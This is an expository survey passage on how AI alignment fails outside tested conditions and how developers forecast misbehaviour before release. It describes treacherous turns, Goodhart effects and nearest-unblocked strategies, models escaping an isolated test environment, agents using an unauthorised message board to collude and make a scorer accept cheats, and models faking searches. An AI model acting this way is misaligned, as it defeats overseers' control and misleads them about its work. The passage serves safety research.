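Developers could avoid many of these surprises if they could predict the side effects of a dataset before using it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with values taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained separate copies of four models, each copy on one of 49 values, and measured how each copy's support for 66 values changed. They scored each change as a share of the possible improvement. For example, if a model sides with honesty in 40% of test scenarios before training on some other value and in 70% afterwards, it has gained 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, so the score is 0.5. If support falls, the score is negative.

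They then checked whether training on one value has more effect on similar values. The rank correlation with the actual effects was only 0.05 when they judged similarity from written descriptions of the values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. It rose to 0.45 when they compared the model's internal activity while it processed answers for and against each value. No such method could score above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than training on the second affects the first. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for choosing which side effects to check first, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks.

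Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked the narrower question of whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. They fine-tuned 17 models on various datasets, then tested forecasting methods on the five most capable models and on datasets the methods had not seen. When leading AI models read a sample of the data and estimated the probability of such an increase, they did little better than chance, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65.

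A more structured method reached 0.80. An AI model rated how strongly the dataset pushed towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. A statistical formula then combined these ratings with how often the failure had followed fine-tuning in other models and how often the target model already showed it. The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for breadth. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the character suggested by the data matters more than the data's subject.

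An AUC of 0.80 means the method usually ranks a harmful combination above a harmless one, but its probabilities are less impressive. About 22% of the test cases led to an increase in the failure, and always predicting 22% would give an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the method. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples the method flagged from a real training set, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but an audit of open-ended conversations showed little benefit.

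A warning can also come during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment tests still detected no problem. But the researchers had identified that feature using prompts that brought out a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about. Liu and colleagues' predictions likewise cover only the 66 values they measured, and Chen and colleagues' forecasts cover only 16 named failures.

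## How new options and an agent's own choices take it outside the tested range

In the experiments on alignment training, researchers chose the new situations, but a system can also create them itself. As it becomes more capable, it can do things it could not do in its tests, and during a long task, each of its actions helps determine what it encounters next. It can therefore leave the tested range even if nobody asks it for anything unusual.

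### A larger set of options

A program that becomes able to find security flaws gains a real option of breaking into a server it is connected to, even if its goal and connection stay the same. In an essay for MIRI, an institute that researches AI alignment, Yudkowsky describes the move to high intelligence as a drastic shift in distribution because it opens up new options like this. He warns that some problems may not show up at lower levels of intelligence, or may return after a first repair seemed to remove them.

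Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, states the problem formally. Let *U* be the measure by which an AI ranks its options, and *V* the value of the outcome by human standards, with zero for the outcome if nobody runs the AI. Let π₁ be the option with the highest expected *U* among those the AI can think of and carry out during development. Let π₂ be the option with the highest expected *U* in the larger set it has later. In simplified form, a context disaster occurs when

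E[*V* | π₁] > 0 and E[*V* | π₂] < 0

where E[*V* | π] is the expected value of *V* if the AI carries out option π. The AI uses the same *U* both times, so its goal does not have to change.

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. With some invented figures, its options might look like this:

| Option | Smiles (*U*) | Human value (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy people's files | 20 | 20 |
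| Tell jokes | 50 | 40 |
| Give people heroin | 500 | −1,000 |

While the AI has only the first three options, it tells jokes, and its developers see it do good every day. Once it can obtain and administer heroin, it switches to doing that. More tests at the earlier stage would not have shown this, because the AI would have kept telling jokes. If the larger set of options contains all the earlier ones, the highest available *U* will rise or stay the same, but *V* may fall.

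In this example, the AI and its developers both expect good results during development. Arbital also describes a "treacherous turn", in which the developers expect a good outcome but the AI already expects one they would consider bad. An AI that understood people well enough could predict that the developers would change its goal if it gave anyone heroin, so it would hold back until they could no longer stop it. In a third class of cases, problems can arise without new options or deception. With more computing power, for instance, an AI might begin to consider extremely unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes, and these could come to dominate its decisions.

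An AI may also have options that its designer didn't think of. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives an example from 2009, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data it receives. He expected this goal to lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would achieve larger gains by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Each stream looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing.

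Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people overlook such options because they search for solutions that appeal to them and resemble ones that usually work. If so, the options missing from a designer's list are more likely than the listed ones to combine a high *U* with a low *V*.

None of this shows that a context disaster will happen. The option in the last row of the table is harmful only because its figures were made up to make it harmful. Whether real systems face such options depends on how *U* and *V* differ, and on whether developers can repair *U* when they notice a problem.

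### Repairing one strategy at a time

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers who try to make such repairs. Their AI maximises human happiness, and at first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers make it more capable, and it starts to plan how to give people heroin. They notice the plan in time and add a large penalty for it. The story then continues as follows:

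| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving them any prohibited drug | Inventing a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Building a separate machine that administers heroin |
| Machines that administer heroin | Paying humans to administer it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people choose it |
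| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Taking out the garbage again |

After the last repair, all seems well. The AI then becomes too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will. It finds a way to make people's brains produce extreme levels of their own opiates, which no penalty covers.

A penalty rules out a plan without removing what made it attractive, so the next plan resembles the last one. Heroin scored highly because it produces intense pleasure, and cocaine does too. The AI behaves well after the final repair, so the programmers may wrongly conclude that they have corrected its goal.

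Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. The first is that the AI searches for whatever best meets some criterion, so when one option is blocked, it can find a similar one. The second is that nobody can describe all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it, but there are too many chemical substitutes for heroin to check. The third is that the AI has no exact criterion for what people value. A chess program doesn't need endless repairs of this type, because its programmers can define checkmate exactly.

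When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a close variant that obeys the letter of the law. According to one reader of a related post, Douglas Lenat's early AI program Eurisko did the same in a naval wargame. When rule changes blocked some of the strategies it had devised, it found similar ones that the new rules allowed.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with much of the reasoning but sees it only as an argument against building an AI that maximises an explicit goal with exceptions added by hand. He considers that design hopeless for many other reasons and expects reasonable people to work on different ones. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever their design, advanced systems will probably search a rich set of options for a maximum. He thinks this would include "approval agents", Christiano's proposed systems that choose the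 actions a human would approve of.

Christiano's point applies to today's language models, whose developers mostly correct behaviour by further training rather than by adding penalties to a written goal. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a correction of this kind. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its makers forbid that. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. The robot could learn what the prohibitions have in common and stop breaking vases of any colour. The post also considers whether a robot could go further and infer from rules about vases, cats and paintings that it must not imprison small children.

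Commenters disagree about whether a bias towards simple rules would help. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a rule with an exception for every colour, but if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits the data. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with it. In the experiments on alignment training, good behaviour carried over to some new situations but not others.

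### Why more options can favour errors

Any *U* that developers can write down or train is an imperfect estimate of *V*. When an AI picks the option with the highest *U*, it tends to pick one that is good but that *U* overrates. Arbital calls this Goodhart's curse, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the rating of each option is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If the AI picks the highest-rated of ten options, the rating of its pick averages about 2.2. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that rating, or about 1.1. The AI therefore overestimates its pick by about 1.1 on average, though the pick is still about 1.1 better than an average option, which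 has a true value of 0.

With 1,000 options, both figures rise to 2.3, and with a million, to 3.4. The true value grows as fast as the overestimate, so the extra options help. If the errors are three times as widely spread as the true values, only a tenth of the rating is true value. The highest-rated of a million options is then only about 1.5 better than average, but that is still an improvement.

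The result changes if very large errors are more common than the bell curve allows. Suppose the errors are as before, except that one option in 1,000 has an error above 10, one in 100,000 has an error above 100, and so on, so that the probability of an error above *x* is 0.1/*x*². Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The average results are:

| Number of options | Overestimate, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
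|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.01 |

With 10 options, the chance that any has a huge error is only about 1%, so the two cases look alike. Among a million options, about a thousand have an error above 10, and the largest error is typically in the hundreds. True values almost never exceed 5, so they barely affect which option ranks first. The AI picks the option with the largest error, and that option's true value is about average. A developer who tested the system with 10 options and then with 100 would see it improve and might expect it to keep improving.

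*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of options rated above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors have very light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

They also examine a common safeguard, in which developers training a language model on ratings penalise it for departing from the model they started with. Developers measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. If the errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed, a model can get very high ratings with almost no divergence. In the example above, a response overrated by 100,000 or more comes up once in 100 billion responses. A model that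 gives such a response once in every 1,000 raises its average rating by at least 100, with a divergence of only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in reward models, the programs that rate responses during training. The ratings mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also used an optimisation method to search for highly overrated text. If a model had used the most overrated text they found in 1% of its responses, its average rating would have risen by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about the two small reward models they tested. But the researchers expect that errors and true values are not independent, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

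*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that a simpler method, generating *n* responses and keeping the highest-rated one, avoids the severe form of this problem for a broad class of ratings. For that class, the rating can grow no faster than a power of the logarithm of *n*. This limits how extreme the rating can get, but not how much of it is error. The class also excludes ratings with tails as heavy as those in the table.

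In these calculations, the worst result is an average option, which may be harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm, and prove that the difference also depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. Optimisation can also do harm if errors and true values are linked, so that the most overrated options tend to be bad. For example, *U* overrates heroin because of the intense pleasure it gives, and that pleasure also makes it addictive.

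Therefore, having more options can make a system with an imperfect goal dangerous only if the system searches them hard and either makes very large errors in rating them or tends to overrate harmful ones. Otherwise, more options usually help.

### How an agent's actions change what it meets

Even an agent that isn't searching for a maximum can leave the tested range by making mistakes. This is easiest to see in imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The records contain only situations the expert reached. If the learner steers a car slightly too far to the left, it may reach a position the expert was never in, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

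Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a bound on the damage that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice in a share ε of the situations the expert meets. Then

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + ε*T*²

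If ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the extra term is 100. The total cost of a 100-step task cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most ε*T*, or 1.

The worst case can arise when a learner always goes wrong on the first step but would copy the expert perfectly in every later situation the expert meets. It agrees with the expert on 99 of the 100 recorded steps, so ε is 0.01. If it can't recover from its first mistake, it fails on all 100 steps.

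*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a less extreme calculation. The learner has a 1% chance of a mistake on each step and cannot recover after the first one. If ε is that chance and *T* is the number of steps, the first mistake comes on step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and the learner loses that step and all later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. Over 100 steps, the expected loss is about 37 steps.

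Collecting more records of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Trained only on a human's laps, it kept falling off however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. They also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program, and it often got stuck against obstacles. The planning program always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the records contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

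In their remedy, called DAgger, the learner does the task and the expert provides the right action for each situation the learner reached. The researchers add these corrections to the data, retrain the learner and repeat the process. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

With this method, the extra cost is roughly *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own path. The factor *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 2, then *u* = 2, and the extra cost in the example is about 2 instead of 100. But if a mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before.

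The method needs an expert who is available throughout training. The number of rounds needed for its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to *uT*, and in the Mario experiment, the researchers collected 5,000 examples in each of 20 rounds. The learner also has to make its mistakes before anyone can correct them. That is harmless in a racing game, but Yudkowsky points out in an essay for MIRI that developers cannot train a powerful AI by letting it do something lethal and then correcting it. For such actions, good behaviour has to carry over from training in safer conditions.

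*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) argues that learning from records alone need not get so much worse on long tasks. It analyses the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that penalises the learner for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert never acts at random and the learner uses the same rule at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the task's length, *T*, rather than *T*². In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner did not fall further behind the expert when the task was longer.

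This result is consistent with the earlier bound, which uses only the average error per step. It shows that errors need not compound severely under good conditions, including that the learner can represent the expert's policy. If the expert acts partly at random, the quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues accept that corrections on the learner's own path may help in practice.

Language-model agents have the same difficulty. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes agents that learn to fix software bugs from a stronger model's work and then reach states missing from their training data. The paper proposes letting the weaker model start a task and having the stronger one take over partway through. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes actions from a weaker and a stronger model during a task, and reports consistent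 gains over ordinary fine-tuning for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Corrections are harder to provide for these agents than for a kart. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) notes that it may not be clear whether an action was right until many steps later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. DAgger also treats the teacher's answers as correct, although the teacher can make mistakes.

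An agent's choices can affect whether anyone checks its work. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent chooses its tools and communication channels, some of which its developers may not monitor. They call this a shift that the agent produces rather than one it encounters. An agent that makes mistakes may use an unmonitored channel by chance, but one that searches for the best way to complete its task may use it because it helps complete the task.

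### Whether it is enough to test a weak system

The philosopher John Danaher describes what he considers a forceful objection to AI catastrophe scenarios. Developers could rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, which should ensure that it poses no existential risk. A similar proposal is to observe the AI while it is still weak and continue developing it only if it behaves well.

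Yudkowsky replies in Arbital with an example in which such tests don't show whether someone can be trusted. Suppose you plan to make a deal on Wednesday with someone who will either give you a billion dollars or cheat you out of ten billion. On Tuesday, you repeatedly ask this person for five-dollar bills and get one every time. Both an altruist and a con man waiting for Wednesday's deal would give you the bills.

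The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the person is a con man divided by its probability if the person is an altruist. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the ratio is about 1, so the bills are almost no evidence either way. If you began with a 10% suspicion that the person was a con man, you should still have it after a thousand bills.

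The ratio is also about 1 for an AI that isn't deceiving anyone, such as the one that maximises smiles, if its tests leave out the options that would lead it to act differently from an AI that cares about people.

The reply is weaker if deceptive systems sometimes reveal themselves. Suppose a deceptive AI fails 1% of tests and an honest AI always passes. The deceptive AI has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so 300 passes reduce a 10% suspicion of deception to about 0.5%. This favours testing systems while they are still poor at deception. However, a system may be too weak to have considered deception, in which case passing the tests reveals little about what it will do later.

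Danaher objected that if Yudkowsky is right, no empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. He later compared the worry to sceptical theism, the view that apparent evils such as malaria may serve a good purpose that humans cannot see. He asked why God could not be pretending to be evil if an AI may be pretending to be good.

Yudkowsky answers that a con man has an obvious reason to seem trustworthy, while the supposed link between malaria and some greater good is strained. He also limits his claim to evidence from short-term outward behaviour. Developers could also monitor an AI's reasoning and keep a permanent record of it, to catch its first intention to hide something before it knew how. A long record of good conduct may therefore be the wrong kind of evidence, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out testing safety in other ways.

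Danaher's proposal also depends on the test environment constraining the AI, and in July 2026 a test environment at OpenAI failed to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was evaluating several models' cybersecurity skills, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to isolate the models from the internet. The models got around these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

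*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary describes about 1,200 agents, which the evaluators had set up in separate, isolated environments without internet access. The agents shared a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then cooperated for days on getting its scoring program to accept the cheats. Through their own actions, the agents gained collaborators and access to outside systems, which gave them options that were not part of the planned test.

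The incident is weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

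## Forecasting failures before release

The warning signs that OpenAI missed suggest that developers could predict some failures if they looked at the right evidence. Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have published forecasts of how often language models will misbehave, then checked them against much larger samples or real use. Many of the forecasts were close, and they are the strongest evidence against the claim that behaviour in use is hard to predict. However, they mostly cover queries and conversations much like the ones they were based on.

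### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each test ended in failure. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely on one occasion and dangerously on another. A query that got a safe answer may have had a one-in-ten chance of getting a dangerous one, or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use it to forecast failures among far more queries than developers can test, as follows:

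1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison, and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). A higher *p* gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test queries, one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, one in 500 reaches the second highest, and one in 100 reaches the tenth.
4. Plot these scores against the logarithms of 1,000, 500 and so on down to 100, and fit a straight line.
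5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. In one, the Gumbel shape, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the sample grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect this shape, but it remains an assumption.

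In terms of *p*, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. If the most dangerous of 100 queries typically has a *p* of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third with 10,000 queries, to about 2.7 (a *p* of about 0.2%), and again with 100,000, to about 1.8 (a *p* of about 1.7%). A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to get a dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts.

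To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured how likely a model was to give one particular harmful answer, because they could calculate this without sampling many answers. They then used a small set of queries to forecast the highest such probability in a large set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

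Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others missed by far more, mostly where the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The advantage was smaller in a test of misaligned choices. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then used these prompts when asking the same model multiple-choice questions on topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell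 curve.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation when many different answers would count as harmful, because developers then have to sample answers to each query. If a query gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model instead. That model often gives harmful answers, and the method corrects for this by weighting each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

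Both methods deal with rare failures whose type developers can name in advance. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and drew both from the same collection. But they point out that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, and people may use it in new settings.

Even without a shift, extrapolation works only if the most dangerous queries are extreme cases of what the test already contains. Suppose one query in 50,000 includes a glitch token that makes the model behave erratically. The scores of 1,000 queries without that token would not reflect this effect, so the extrapolated line would fall well below the true value.

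### Replaying real conversations

For a product already in use, developers can take better test queries from people's conversations with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations, remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and have the new model reply instead. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the replies that show known kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show that fault after release.

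The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. They registered their first forecasts before the model's release. Williams and colleagues explain that they later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results are therefore blind forecasts that the team completed after the release.

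OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly a factor of ten or more. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 in 100,000, so anyone who knew which faults were common and which were rare would get a high correlation.

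Comparing the simulation with other forecasts is a fairer test. OpenAI's usual safety tests include a set of hard prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

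The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates than the hard prompts did in six of nine categories. Its estimates were originally better in eight, but after seeing the outcomes the researchers found and corrected an error that had put the hard prompts at a disadvantage. They do not treat the corrected result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

The simulation did about as well as a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. However, nobody knows beforehand which categories will change that much, and the forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in all of them. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes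 than for estimating rates that stay roughly the same.

### An unknown failure and a missed forecast

The simulation can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers call this "calculator hacking", and it was the only significant new misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. When they later simulated the release from older conversations, their audit found it.

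The conversations were ordinary, but GPT-5.1 failed in them in a new way. This is direct evidence that developers can discover a kind of situation they had not imagined. But it is a single case, and the researchers knew about the fault when they ran the audit. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for the same fault. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11 in 100,000.

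To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference was mainly due to the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. At least between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, changes in what people asked therefore mattered less than failures to reproduce the model's working conditions. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the simulation's software and the real product's, which it has since changed.

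Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it can still pose a serious risk if the system is used widely enough. The paper suggests that developers could deliberately include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for the extra cases.

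New types of fault must be more common to be detected. After the release of GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out, with 95% confidence, any new type that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 replies. They assume that there are at most ten new types and that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times. In a chatbot that gives a million replies a day, a fault just below that rate would still occur nearly 30 times a day.

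Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations.

### Simulating tools

When a model only writes replies, developers can replay a conversation from its text. An agent's next step may also depend on the files in a folder, the contents of a website or whether a server was down. A single task can involve hundreds of such interactions, and recreating the conditions for all of them is often impractical. Developers could connect the new model to the real systems instead, but it could then cause the harm they are testing for, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

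OpenAI's researchers therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. They tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. It could consult the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and some read-only network services.

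A judge model then saw the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that a different judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time.

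These are good results for a difficult problem, but they depend on the new model doing roughly what the old one did. The simulator can copy the recorded response if the new model issues the same command, and adapt it if the command is similar. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path. The simulator then has to invent more of the environment, and the new model's behaviour is also hardest to infer from the old one's in these cases.

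### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have access to OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its users got free access to two older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let what they wrote be published. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations.

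Although the conversations were two to three years old, the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about three on average. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, though nobody could have seen that behaviour in the original replies.

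Old conversations can thus reveal faults that only a new model has, which suggests that earlier evidence can remain useful when usage changes. But the accuracy of the forecasts depended on the type of fault. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task with tools.

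Outside researchers also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, though that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error in forecasting misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

### Learning from users' reactions

Developers can also look for unknown failures after release, when they no longer have to guess what people will ask. In Sheahan's method from January 2026, for example, AI judges review conversations where the user's mood worsened. Some faults are recognisable only at this stage. The user who lost data to a spreadsheet macro had made an ambiguous request. The code fit one possible reading of it, and only the user's complaint showed that this reading was wrong.

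In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. Once developers identify a fault like this, they can count it in later simulations. False claims of background work are one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Sheahan found that more capable judge models were better at spotting faults and rating their severity, so the method may improve as models do.

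Developers can quickly detect a common, minor fault after release. Suppose a new fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the judges have an independent 50% chance of recognising each case. With a million conversations a day, about ten people encounter the fault daily, and the chance that the judges miss all ten cases is about one in 1,000. The developers can then correct the fault before it affects many more people.

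This does not help the first ten people, and it does not help when a single failure does irreparable damage. The harm must also leave a trace in the conversation. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges noticed it only because they mistook the distress expressed in the message for the user's own. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The possible victim was not part of the conversation, and a scammer satisfied with the response would have given the judges no reason to look.

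### Situations that only a new model creates

These methods cover different parts of the problem. The table sorts them by the three cases described at the start, and divides unforeseen kinds by whether the situations already occur with the earlier model.

| Case | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Known kind, rare in testing | Extrapolate from elicitation probabilities | Count failures in real use |
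| Known kind, more common in use than in older tests | Replay recent conversations | Count failures in real use |
| Unforeseen kind, in situations the earlier model already met | Audit the replayed conversations | Study users' reactions |
| Unforeseen kind, in situations that arise only with the new model | None of these methods | Study users' reactions, if the harm is visible |

The gap in the last row exists because the forecasts replay conversations with an earlier model, which cannot contain situations that only the new model's abilities will create. For example, people do not give a week-long project to a model that loses track after an hour, so no record of the older model includes the fifth day of such a project. These situations are outside the support of the distribution from which the developers draw their tests, so replaying more conversations does not help.

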